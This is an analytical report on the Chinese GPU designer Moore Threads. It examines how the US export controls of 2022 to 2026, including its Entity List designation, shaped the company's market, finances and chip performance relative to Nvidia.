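# What Moore Threads reveals about the effectiveness of US chip export controls

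## Moore Threads and the US rules that apply to it

Moore Threads is a Chinese company that designs graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many calculations in parallel. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images for games, but this parallel arithmetic also suits training and running AI models. Zhang Jianzhong, who had headed Nvidia's business in China, founded the company in Beijing in October 2020. Its early investors included ByteDance and Tencent, two of China's largest internet companies. Moore Threads announced its first products in March 2022, a graphics card for desktop computers and another for servers. Its products now range from gaming cards to complete AI servers. It ranks behind Huawei and Cambricon among Chinese designers of AI chips.

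The US government put Moore Threads on a trade blacklist in October 2023. The company has since listed its shares in Shanghai and grown quickly, and analysts cite it both as proof that US export controls work and as proof that they backfire. Judging between these views requires knowing what each rule forbids and who it applies to, because most of the rules that affect Moore Threads do not name it.

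Moore Threads is "fabless", meaning that it owns no chip factory. It sends its designs to a foundry, such as TSMC in Taiwan or SMIC in China, which makes chips for other firms. Foundries label each generation of their technology as a process node, such as 12 nm, 7 nm or 5 nm. The numbers no longer measure any part of the chip, but a smaller number means denser transistors, which allow more computing from the same area and electricity. Moore Threads' first chips used a 12 nm process. An AI chip also needs memory that can supply data as fast as the processor can use it. This is usually high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips placed right beside the processor. A fabless designer therefore depends on other companies for both manufacturing and memory, and US rules restrict both.

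### The 2022 controls and the Entity List

The later rules all build on a package from 7 October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces US export controls, says the package changed controls in two areas, advanced computing and semiconductor manufacturing. The computing rules stopped Nvidia from selling its best AI chips of the time, the A100 and H100, to buyers in China without a licence. The manufacturing rules denied Chinese factories the American equipment needed for advanced chips. They also limited how US citizens and companies could help those factories, even where no American goods were involved, according to a summary on the legal site JD Supra.

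The same package introduced two new foreign direct product rules. Such rules extend US jurisdiction to goods made abroad with American technology, software or machinery. Advanced foundries everywhere use American tools, so the US government can control a chip that a Taiwanese company makes in Taiwan for a Chinese customer.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Entity List Additions* (2023), a notice that took effect on 17 October 2023, is the first of these measures to name Moore Threads. (Some press accounts date the listing to 2022, probably because they confuse it with the earlier package.) Suppliers need a US licence to send controlled items to the foreign organisations on the Entity List. The notice added 13 Chinese entities, including Moore Threads' companies in Beijing, Chengdu and Shanghai and several belonging to Biren, a rival GPU designer. BIS's stated reason was that these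 firms develop advanced computing chips, which can provide AI capabilities for weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons systems and surveillance. BIS listed Moore Threads for developing such chips and did not allege in the notice that it had supplied the Chinese military.

The listing requires anyone supplying Moore Threads with any item under US export jurisdiction to get a licence, whether the item is design software, test equipment or an ordinary component. BIS reviews applications under a "presumption of denial", meaning it will normally refuse them. The only exception was for goods already in transit on 17 October, which had until 16 November to arrive. A committee drawn from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and sometimes the Treasury, can add a company to the list by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one.

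The entry also carries a "footnote 4" designation, which places Moore Threads under the Entity List foreign direct product rule in section 734.9(e)(2) of the export regulations. This rule controls chips according to the customer rather than their performance, which is the test in the separate rule for advanced computing chips, section 734.9(h). A gaming chip well below every performance threshold therefore still needs a licence if Moore Threads ordered it and a foundry made it with American tools. The law firm Hughes Hubbard's *U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security Rule* states that foundries producing chips for the listed firms need a BIS licence before they may send them. Moore Threads thus lost its legal route to TSMC for its whole range, including gaming cards, three years after its founding.

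### Memory, and the burden of proof on foundries

In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security introduced controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) also extended US jurisdiction over more foreign-made goods. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) lists eight new and eight revised categories of controlled goods, covering HBM, chipmaking equipment and the related software and technology. The HBM controls apply to China as a whole. Moore Threads already could not buy controlled items directly, so its main loss was indirect supply, because unlisted Chinese distributors and packaging firms now needed a licence too. The equipment controls affected Chinese factories, the only ones the company could still use after it lost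 access to TSMC.

A gap remained because a foundry knows the design it is making and the name on the order, but may not know who the real customer is or where the chip will end up. A listed company could therefore order through an unlisted one. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), published that January and usually called the foundry due diligence rule, addressed this by reversing the burden of proof. A foundry or packaging company handling a logic chip (one that computes rather than stores data) made at the 16/14 nm node or below must presume that the chip belongs to the controlled class of advanced AI chips, number 3A090.a on the US control list, and that its designer intends it for data centres. The chip needs a licence unless someone rebuts the presumption.

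The rule left three ways to rebut it. The Korean trade newspaper ETNews sets them out in an article by 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*:

- The designer holds approved or authorised status with the US government.
- The foundry itself verifies that the chip is not of the controlled kind.
- A packaging company on a US-approved list packages the chip and confirms that it has fewer than a set number of transistors, normally 30 billion.

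Transistor count is a rough measure of computing power, but a packaging company can check it without trusting the designer's description of the chip's purpose. An Nvidia H100 has about 80 billion transistors. The approved list includes 24 packaging companies worldwide, six of them Korean. The designers that relied on the two verification routes were mostly small ones without approved status.

How strictly the government applied these rules is less clear. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* reports that a House member called on the government to enforce a Biden-era rule on chipmakers' due diligence, which suggests that enforcement was in doubt.

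### The H200 exception

Up to this point almost every step had tightened the controls. In December 2025 President Trump decided to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a chip more capable than anything it could legally sell there before. To see how BIS drew the line one needs the unit in which US rules measure chips, total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the numbers used

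An H200 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and 989 × 16 gives a TPP of about 15,800. (Nvidia also advertises a figure twice as high, which relies on skipping zeros in the data, but the rules exclude it.) The TPP is about the same for 8-bit numbers, because the chip does roughly twice as many operations at half the bit length. Since October 2023, the strictest control has applied to data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, so the H200 scores more than three times the limit.

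The new policy therefore needed an exception, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) issued on 13 January 2026. The exception replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, if the exporter meets certain conditions. One is independent testing in a US laboratory before export, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). Covington adds that the change covers only exports from the United States, and that applications to send the same chips to China from a third country, or to transfer them within China, still face a presumption of denial. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) explains that the chips were also routed through the United States so that the government could collect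 a 25% tariff on them.

Nvidia sold few H200 chips in China at first, despite having US permission. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*. The chips also needed Chinese import licences. The Chinese government approved the first deliveries in August, to ByteDance and Tencent, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Both were early backers of Moore Threads, which competes with Nvidia. Each was understood to have US permission to buy up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

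On 17 November 2026 Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive after Jensen Huang's resignation, said that the company had stopped shipping the chips to China after selling US$2.4 billion worth, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia stopped by choice, not because of a new ban. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quotes the company's chair, Harvey Jones, as saying that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace". Nvidia could resume shipments, so Moore Threads cannot count on Nvidia's absence as it could if the law required it.

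### The rule of November 2026

A day before Kress spoke, BIS had filed the largest change to the controls in almost two years. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, which means that it binds at once, from 19 November, while the agency still takes comments. Unusually, BIS did not draft it alone. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. ("Super intelligence" is the term that a recent executive order substitutes for "artificial intelligence".)

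If a chip designer or its ultimate parent is based in China or another country of concern, only approved or authorised status can now overcome the presumption. The foundry's own verification and the approved packager's transistor count are no longer accepted. The same now applies to designers in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. 이 describes the aim as stopping Chinese investors from setting up front companies in Southeast Asia, dividing a design into chips that each stay under the transistor limit, and having Korean or Taiwanese foundries make them.

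The new restriction had a limited effect on Moore Threads, which already needed a licence for anything a foreign foundry made for it with American tools. Proving that a chip was too weak for the 3A090.a class would not have removed that requirement. The restriction falls on Chinese designers that are not on the Entity List, and on any unlisted firm that might have ordered chips on Moore Threads' behalf. If anything, it means the company's unlisted Chinese rivals now face limits closer to its own.

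The rest of the rule covers ways for Chinese companies to get computing power without buying chips. Until November they could rent it. BIS had taken the view in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export, so a data centre in Malaysia could legally rent a Chinese customer chips that nobody could legally ship to China. The law firm Wiley traces this history in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

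"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. An H200 has a TPP of 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to about 760 H200s, or 95 servers with the usual eight chips each. That is small compared with a large training cluster, which has tens of thousands of chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the threshold also applies to linked data centres taken together, so splitting the work between sites does not avoid it. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule has one sizeable exemption, for commercial recommender systems such as those run by online shops and social media companies.

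Advanced chips bound for the five newly added countries now need a licence, with an exception for companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States. BIS also formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that it had never enforced. Morrison Foerster considers it a major development that BIS withdrew this rule but kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips and the Advanced Compute Manufacturing licence exception.

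### What "effective" could mean

Disputes over whether these controls work often run together different goals, and the rules themselves do not all serve the same one.

The Entity listing targets particular firms. It is effective if Moore Threads makes worse chips, makes fewer of them, or makes them later and at greater cost than it would have if it had stayed unlisted and kept its access to TSMC. The company's growth alone cannot show whether the listing is effective, because there is no way to observe how it would have done with that access.

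The HBM controls and the remote access rule aim more broadly to limit the total computing power available to Chinese AI developers. That total includes chips from Huawei and other Chinese designers, legal imports, smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. A control can hurt one firm without reducing the total. For example, if Chinese foundries can make only a limited number of advanced chips and Huawei takes the share Moore Threads loses, the listing changes who sells the chips but not how many are made.

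A third goal is to keep the United States ahead in AI, which depends only on the gap between the two countries. China's computing power could double and the US lead would still grow if America's tripled. BIS has used this goal to justify both loosening and tightening the controls. Its January 2026 rule, which opened the way for H200 sales to China, cites "the need to maintain the United States' technological superiority". Those sales also show that the goals can conflict, since every chip Nvidia shipped added to China's computing power but may also have replaced an order for Moore Threads.

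Rising sales at Moore Threads therefore count against the claim that being put on the US Entity List crippled the company. They are much weaker evidence about China's total computing power, most of which comes from other sources, and they are not evidence about the American lead without a count of American chips as well.

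## Did the controls hold the company back or create its market?

Analysts disagree about Moore Threads, but most agree that China is short of good AI chips. Some see the shortage as proof that the controls work, since causing it was their purpose. Others see it as the reason a start-up could find buyers at all. Both views can be right, because a shortage hurts a country's AI developers and helps any firm with chips to sell.

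### McGuire's count of Chinese computing power

Chris McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025) makes the most detailed case that the controls work. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, published it a week after the decision to allow H200 sales to China. McGuire has a stake in the answer because he held a senior technology post on President Biden's National Security Council, according to ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, and the Biden administration wrote most of the rules he defends.

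McGuire took each chip's performance, in TPP, from the roadmaps Nvidia and Huawei published in 2025. He multiplied it by the number of chips he expected each company to make. Huawei's output is uncertain, so he ran two cases. The median case starts from the top of the range of public estimates, and the high case doubles it.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei chips, median case | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
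| Huawei chips, high case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
| Nvidia chips | 4.5 million | 6.75 million | 10.1 million |
| Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's, high case | 5% | 4% | 2% |

McGuire expected Huawei to fall further behind Nvidia even in the high case, where it goes from making 18 chips for every 100 of Nvidia's to making 40. He projected that the gap between their best chips would widen from about five times in 2025 to seventeen times by late 2027. He attributed the widening gap to US and allied equipment controls, which keep Chinese factories at the 7 nm node, and concluded that Huawei is "evidence that the controls are working".

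McGuire's forecast for 2026 has held up better on how Huawei's computing power compares with Nvidia's than on how many chips Huawei makes. The research group Epoch AI (2026) estimates that Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025, which matches McGuire's high case, and will make 1.5 million in 2026, halfway between his two cases. It still estimates Huawei's computing power in 2026 at under 4% of Nvidia's, with an upper limit of 6%. Epoch AI used much the same method as McGuire, so the agreement supports his inputs more than his method.

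Later events undercut his view that China's refusal to import Nvidia's weaker H20 chip was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to obtain better ones. After Washington offered the H200, Beijing approved no deliveries until August 2026.

McGuire mentions Moore Threads only in an appendix, among the firms he left out. He expected counting them to widen the US lead, because Huawei probably accounts for more of China's output than Nvidia does of America's. Moore Threads would barely change the total. Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market* (2026), a Reuters story on data from the market research firm IDC, reports that Huawei shipped about 812,000 cards in 2025. The smallest Chinese vendor it names, Iluvatar CoreX, shipped about 50,000, and Moore Threads, which it doesn't name, probably shipped fewer. Even if Moore Threads' cards were as powerful as Huawei's,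 50,000 of them would provide roughly 0.3% of Nvidia's computing power.

Moore Threads could therefore grow many times over without contradicting McGuire. His figures also don't show whether the controls hurt the company. A small designer like Moore Threads faces the same limits at Chinese foundries as Huawei and has less money and influence, but it may also pick up customers Huawei cannot supply.

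### A risk and a selling point

In the prospectus it filed in June 2025 for its Shanghai flotation, Moore Threads called US sanctions a significant risk. But the company also said that export controls were speeding up the move to domestic chips, according to Blackwood in *Chinese GPU IPOs*.

中信证券, the bank that sponsored the flotation, warned in its *关于摩尔线程智能科技（北京）股份有限公司首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市之发行保荐书* (2025) that replacing suppliers lost to the Entity Listing could add costs, and that further restrictions could, in an extreme case, make revenue fall sharply. It also wrote that foreign restrictions and data-security needs were pushing China's GPU market towards domestic products. Neither passage is neutral, since companies disclose risks broadly to protect themselves and describe their markets to attract investors. In its final prospectus, *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市招股说明书* (2025), 摩尔线程 called self-reliance in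 GPUs strategically important for China and admitted that it still trailed Nvidia in research strength, core technology and customers.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues that cutting off US suppliers gives Chinese companies both a stronger incentive and a larger market opportunity to replace them (ITIF, 2025). Sales then pay for research, which produces better chips and more sales. Moore Threads' sales have only recently begun to pay for its research. The company spent 3.8 billion yuan on research and development from 2022 to 2024, far more than it earned, so investors paid for most of it. In the first nine months of 2026, its gross profit of 1.77 billion yuan exceeded its research spending of 1.34 billion.

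Jensen Huang was the best-known advocate of this view while he was chief executive of Nvidia. 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) recounts his repeated complaints that US policy forced Nvidia to hand a US$50 billion market to Huawei. He also told the Associated Press that Nvidia had held about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls, a figure that appears in ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). Nvidia had a commercial interest in looser rules. Huang's argument is also about market share in China, whereas McGuire's is about total computing power. Nvidia could lose most of its Chinese sales and still move further ahead of Huawei in total output.

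### Costs now, gains later

A third view is that the controls both hold Moore Threads back and create its market, with effects that change over time. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, both US research organisations, made this argument to The Cipher Brief. Rasser said that controls gain time, and that keeping China dependent on Western technology indefinitely was never realistic. Sanders thought that China would probably build a fully domestic AI chip industry eventually, and that the real choice was whether to help it compete in the meantime.

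In *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (AI Frontiers, July 2025), the historian Chris Miller found that restrictions on chipmaking tools had badly slowed Chinese chip production, but restrictions on the chips themselves had not stopped Chinese labs from building competitive models. He also argued that Chinese companies still wanted large numbers of US chips because domestic ones were not available at scale. He was writing before Beijing began steering buyers away from Nvidia in earnest.

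If this view is right, the controls should have hurt Moore Threads at first, starting with the loss of TSMC in October 2023, and helped it later as customers switched to domestic suppliers. The company's accounts fit that order, though they cannot prove what caused it.

### Growth from a very low base

The figures below are in millions of yuan. Those for periods up to mid-2025 come from the sponsor's filing, and the later ones come from two reports on the company's third-quarter results, 上海证券报's *单季扣非净利润转正 境内外机构加仓国产GPU龙头* (2026) and 卜's *摩尔线程Q3营收同比增长1773.9%，归母净利润4926万元扭亏为盈*. Some are differences between published totals.

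| Period | Revenue | Net profit | Profit excluding one-off items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 46 | −1,894 | −1,467 |
| 2024 | 438 | −1,618 | −1,633 |
| First half of 2025 | 702 | −271 | −317 |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 83 | −453 | not available |
| First half of 2026 | 1,736 | −12 | −151 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 1,552 | 49 | 20 |

The company had forecast 2025 revenue of 1.2 to 1.5 billion yuan, according to Peddie in *Moore Threads files IPO, raises $1.1 billion*. Actual 2025 revenue was below 1.74 billion yuan, because revenue in the first half of 2026 alone exceeded the 2025 total, according to Chi (2026) in *China’s ‘Nvidia alternative’ Moore Threads posts 147.42% growth in H1 revenue*.

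The most quoted figure is the 1,774% rise in revenue in the third quarter of 2026, to 18.7 times its level a year earlier. That earlier quarter was unusually poor, with revenue of only about 83 million yuan, compared with an average of about 351 million a quarter in the first half of 2025. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about 4.4 times that average, which is still very fast growth. Quarterly results swing this much partly because the company has few customers. Its five largest accounted for more than 80% of revenue in every period the sponsor's filing covers, so the timing of one large delivery can greatly change a quarter's revenue.

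Excluding one-off items, Moore Threads earned only 20 million yuan in the third quarter, or 1.3% of revenue, and lost 131 million over the first nine months. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of what it sells, fell from about 62% to 54% over the year. 卜 notes that the company does not break margins down by product, so outsiders cannot tell whether lower prices or higher supply costs caused the fall. Either way, protection from Nvidia has not spared the company from competition with other Chinese suppliers or from rising costs.

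Cash flow was much weaker than profit. Over the nine months, operations used 3.31 billion yuan in cash, slightly more than the company's revenue of 3.29 billion. Inventories rose by 2.03 billion to 3.36 billion, which the company attributed to expanding production and strategic stockpiling. Selling those chips could recover much of the cash, but the company will have to write down any that customers do not want.

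Moore Threads raised the money to operate this way on the stock market. It floated in Shanghai on 5 December 2025, selling 70 million shares at 114.28 yuan each and raising 8 billion yuan. The nine-month cash outflow equals about two fifths of that sum. Yicai Global's *Moore Threads Falls by Limit After Chinese GPU Maker’s First Share Unlock* reports that the shares closed their first day up 425%, at 600.50 yuan, and peaked at 941.08 four trading days later. On 7 September 2026, when 25.8 million restricted shares became tradable, the price fell by the daily limit of 20% to 415.48. Another 185.9 million shares, almost 40% of the company, are due to unlock on 7 December 2026. By late November, after the new US rule on foundries, the price had already dropped to about 265 yuan, still more than double the flotation price.

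### Who took Nvidia's place

Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, 44% fewer than a year earlier, according to IDC. Its market share fell to 34%, from 55% for the whole of 2025, while Huawei's reached 28%. Alibaba's chip unit T-Head followed with 7%, Cambricon with 5%, Baidu's Kunlunxin with 4% and Hygon with 3%, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Nine of the eleven Chinese suppliers that IDC tracks increased their shipments. Press reports on the data gave no figure for Moore Threads.

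The mix of chips also changed. 魏 (2026), in *流片不确定性升温，国产GPU四小龙股价集体重挫*, reports that GPU shipments fell 26% to 991,000. Shipments of other accelerators, which are designed for AI alone, rose by nearly 80% to 1.016 million and overtook GPUs for the first time. Nvidia accounts for the whole decline in GPU shipments. Calculated from IDC's percentages, GPU shipments by all other makers, including the American company AMD, rose from roughly 130,000 to 310,000. Shipments of other accelerators rose by about 450,000, so most of the sales that Nvidia lost probably went to designs unlike those of Moore Threads.

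The total market, by the same arithmetic, grew only about 5%, from about 1.9 million cards in the first half of 2025 to about 2.0 million a year later. Nvidia's shipments fell by about 530,000 while other suppliers' rose by about 640,000. Measured in cards, Chinese suppliers therefore grew mainly by replacing Nvidia. The figures don't measure computing power, because IDC counts a weak card the same as a strong one.

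Other estimates put Nvidia's share much lower. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reported that it had reached zero, and TrendForce, another market research firm, expected Chinese products to take nearly 90% of the high-end market in 2026. Nvidia may have been selling mostly weaker chips, which would reconcile these figures with IDC's. As 凤凰网 points out, IDC did not specify which products made up Nvidia's 34%, or whether they included advanced chips such as the B200. Few could have been H200s, because so few had reached China by July.

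### Beijing's part in the boom

US rules alone cannot explain Nvidia's fall in 2026, because Washington had loosened them in January while Chinese policy was becoming more restrictive. From August to November 2025, Chinese authorities urged companies, especially those with state links, to avoid the H20, according to Peddie. *2026上半年數據！輝達中國AI晶片出貨大減44% 市佔1/3強* (劉, 2026) reports that the import approvals that delayed the H200 also cover other Nvidia chips that comply with US rules. Many local governments built computing centres under implicit instructions to "buy Chinese". In February, the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) warned that Beijing could limit the spread of American chips by approving imports selectively or requiring purchases of domestic chips in return.

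Whether this weakens the substitution argument depends on why Beijing acted. If it was responding to years of US restrictions, its policy is one way the controls created a market for Moore Threads. If it would have acted anyway, the controls did less to create that market. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025), a think tank that favours strict controls, takes the second view. It argues that US chip controls only took shape after 2019 and so did not start China's drive for self-sufficiency, though they made it much harder. State funding supports that chronology because it began before 2019. The Cipher Brief cites an industry estimate of well over US$150 billion from 2014 to 2030.

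Yet by Huang's account, Nvidia still held about 95% of the market eight years after that funding began. The subsidies had funded Chinese suppliers, but few customers had left Nvidia. The large shift came only after the US controls, which suggests that the controls gave buyers and officials a reason to switch that the subsidies had not, though there may have been other reasons too.

The state also helped Moore Threads raise capital. Caixin Global's *Chinese Chipmaker Moore Threads Gets Fast Track Approval to $1.1 Billion IPO* (2025) reports that the Shanghai exchange's listing committee cleared the IPO less than three months after receiving the application, despite the company's heavy losses. The Standard describes a wider effort to speed up chip companies' share offerings in pursuit of self-sufficiency. Xie (2025), in *Survival, not scale*, saw the rush to list as a sign of weakness, arguing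 that companies needed the money to continue their research because private capital was drying up and controls limited access to tools and foundries. Moore Threads' accounts partly support this, since the company could hardly have financed its 2026 inventories from its own earnings.

Moore Threads attributes its 2026 growth to demand for AI computing, while Caixin Global (2026) attributes growth at Cambricon, Hygon and Moore Threads to both rapid business adoption of AI and the US controls. The AI boom explains why Chinese companies wanted more computing power, but not why they bought it from Moore Threads. In an open market, much of that spending would probably have gone to Nvidia.

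Research that could separate these causes is scarce. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) comes closest. It uses triple differencing, which compares patent applications before and after US restrictions, in affected and unaffected fields, and across groups of applicants or patent offices. In affected fields, US patent applications fell by 12% to 90% relative to those from other foreign regions. Chinese applications in the United States fell by 9% to 40% relative to those at the European and international patent offices. The study suggests that a shrinking American market weakened the incentive to innovate for Chinese companies that had focused on it. This may not apply to Moore Threads, which sells mainly in China, where its market was growing. Patent counts are also a poor measure of sales or chip quality.

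### Without the controls, or without the Entity Listing

Whether the controls helped Moore Threads depends on what they are compared with. The first alternative is no US chip controls at all. Moore Threads would then have kept TSMC as its manufacturer. Miller argues that SMIC would also have obtained the most advanced lithography machines from 2019 and become the world's second-largest maker of advanced AI chips, which would have given Chinese designers a strong foundry at home. Moore Threads would probably have made better chips but sold fewer of them, because it would have had to compete with Nvidia's newest chips for customers whose software already ran on Nvidia hardware. A start-up with revenue of 46 million yuan in 2022 would have struggled to win many data-centre orders on those terms.

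Suppose Washington had kept the general controls but left Moore Threads off the Entity List. Nvidia's best chips would still have been unavailable in China, and TSMC could have kept making any Moore Threads design below the performance limits. The company would have had most of the protection from competition, with fewer restrictions. The Entity Listing therefore almost certainly held it back, even if the wider controls helped it.

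Comparing Moore Threads' shipments with its rivals' gives a rough check on whether the Entity Listing hurt it. In October 2023 the US listed Moore Threads and Biren but not two other GPU start-ups, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX. In IDC's data for 2025, MetaX had 4% of Chinese vendors' shipments, or about 66,000 cards, and Iluvatar had 3%. Press accounts of the data mention neither Moore Threads nor Biren, which suggests that both shipped less. That would be consistent with the listing having hurt them, but four companies are a small sample, and they differ in their products, launch dates and customers.

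## How its chips and software compare with Nvidia's

Customers who cannot get Nvidia's best chips may settle for weaker ones, so Moore Threads' sales growth is poor evidence of its chips' quality. Specifications and training results are better evidence, although most come from Moore Threads itself. Its two main cards for AI data centres are the MTT S4000 from 2023 and the MTT S5000 from 2024, which is still its flagship.

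The table compares Moore Threads' chips with five Nvidia chips. The figures come from the manufacturers, except for the S5000's speed, which is inferred as explained below. None is an independent measurement. Peak speeds and TPP are for 16-bit numbers and, as in the US rules, leave out the gain from skipping zeros.

| Chip | Year | Trillion 16-bit operations per second | TPP | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Chip-to-chip links |
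|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTT S4000 | 2023 | 100 | 1,600 | 48 GB | 0.77 TB/s | 240 GB/s |
| MTT S5000 | 2024 | about 500 | about 8,000 | 80 GB | 1.6 TB/s | about 800 GB/s |
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 | 312 | 5,000 | 80 GB | 2.0 TB/s | 600 GB/s |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 989 | 15,800 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 900 GB/s |
| Nvidia H20 | 2024 | 148 | 2,400 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 900 GB/s |
| Nvidia H200 | 2024 | 989 | 15,800 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 900 GB/s |
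| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | about 2,250 | about 36,000 | 288 GB | 8.0 TB/s | 1,800 GB/s |

The S4000's memory and link figures come from Moore Threads' product page, *MTT S4000*, and its speed comes from company figures in Wccftech's *Moore Threads Unveils MTT S4000 GPU*. The B300's TPP under US rules is higher than the table shows, because the rules use a chip's highest result across all bit lengths and the B300 is especially fast on 4-bit numbers. Nvidia scheduled a faster generation, Rubin, for the second half of 2026.

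Moore Threads' S5000 is almost certainly about half as fast as Nvidia's H100 at 16-bit precision. Moore Threads' *2025年年度报告*, its annual report for 2025, gives the S5000 a peak of 1,000 trillion operations per second but no bit length. The company's white paper *MTT S5000 Prefill-as-a-Service 技术白皮书* (2026) estimates that a server with eight S5000s could earn 646,000 yuan a month, or 161,500 yuan for every thousand trillion operations per second. This implies a speed of 4,000 trillion for the server and 500 trillion for each card. Chips are usually half as fast at 16-bit as at 8-bit, so the advertised 1,000 trillion is almost certainly the 8-bit figure. Comparing it with the H100's 16-bit figure of 989 trillion would make the two chips look equal.

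### Why peak speed misleads

A chip running a language model answers a prompt in two stages. It first reads the whole prompt at once ("prefill"), and its arithmetic speed is mostly what limits this stage. It then writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time ("decode"). It must fetch the model's parameters from memory again for each token, so memory bandwidth usually limits how fast it can write.

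A model with 70 billion parameters stored as 8-bit numbers fills 70 GB. An S5000 needs at least 44 milliseconds to read all of it, which it must do for each token, so a single user gets at most about 23 tokens per second. The same calculation gives limits of 57 for an H20 and 69 for an H200. The H20 could therefore generate tokens two and a half times as fast as the S5000, despite having less than a third of its arithmetic speed. Serving many users together helps, because one reading of the parameters then produces a token for each of them, but the chip must still fetch every user's stored context separately.

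A Moore Threads white paper proposes working around this weakness by using S5000s to read prompts and an unnamed card with high memory bandwidth to write answers. The second card runs CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, so it is presumably an Nvidia product. The S5000 would then replace only part of the Nvidia hardware, and the system would still depend on a supply of the rest.

Links between cards matter most in training, when cards must constantly exchange results. The S5000's links are nearly as fast as the H100's, but the number of cards they join also matters. Nvidia sells racks that join 72 GPUs at full speed. In its annual report, published in April 2026, Moore Threads said it planned a 256-GPU system called the MTT C256. The company demonstrated the system that July, according to TechNode's *Moore Threads packs 256 GPUs into its MTT C256 system* (2026), but a demonstration doesn't show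 that customers are using it.

Real training also reaches only part of a chip's peak speed. Engineers measure that part as model FLOPs utilisation (MFU):

MFU = (tokens processed per second × operations the model needs per token) ÷ (number of cards × peak operations per second)

Moore Threads reports reaching 60% of peak computing speed with dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. The figure is 40% for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few specialised parts of the network and so spend more time moving data between cards. Meta reported 38% to 43% when it trained its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,000 H100s. If Moore Threads measured its 60% against the 16-bit peak, each S5000 does about 300 trillion useful operations per second, compared with roughly 375 to 425 trillion for each of Meta's H100s.

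That would put the S5000 at 70% to 80% of an H100 in training. Moore Threads similarly claims on its product page, *MTT S5000*, that the card achieves over 74% of the performance of "leading international flagship products" in core training tasks. The comparison is rough, though, because Meta was training a much larger model.

The product page's other comparisons are harder to interpret because its footnotes list three baselines, whose specifications match the H100, H20 and A100, without linking them to particular claims. For example, Moore Threads claims that the S5000 reads 16,000-token prompts 2.5 times as fast as a foreign flagship. That is implausible against an H100, which has twice the S5000's arithmetic speed, but quite possible against an H20. In 2025, while preparing to sell shares, the company made the more modest claim that the same card could compete with the A100 in some areas,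 according to FT中文网's *Moore Threads taps China IPO investors as it faces challenges, opportunities*. The article pointed out that the A100 was already five years old.

### Documented training and inference

The clearest comparison comes from *RoboBrain 2.5* (2026), a paper about an 8-billion-parameter AI model for robots. The developers trained it once on 512 Nvidia GPUs and once on 1,024 Moore Threads GPUs, using the same 12.4 million samples. The final loss, a measure of error that training is meant to reduce, differed by 0.62%, and the two versions had the same average benchmark score. Some settings differed slightly between the runs.

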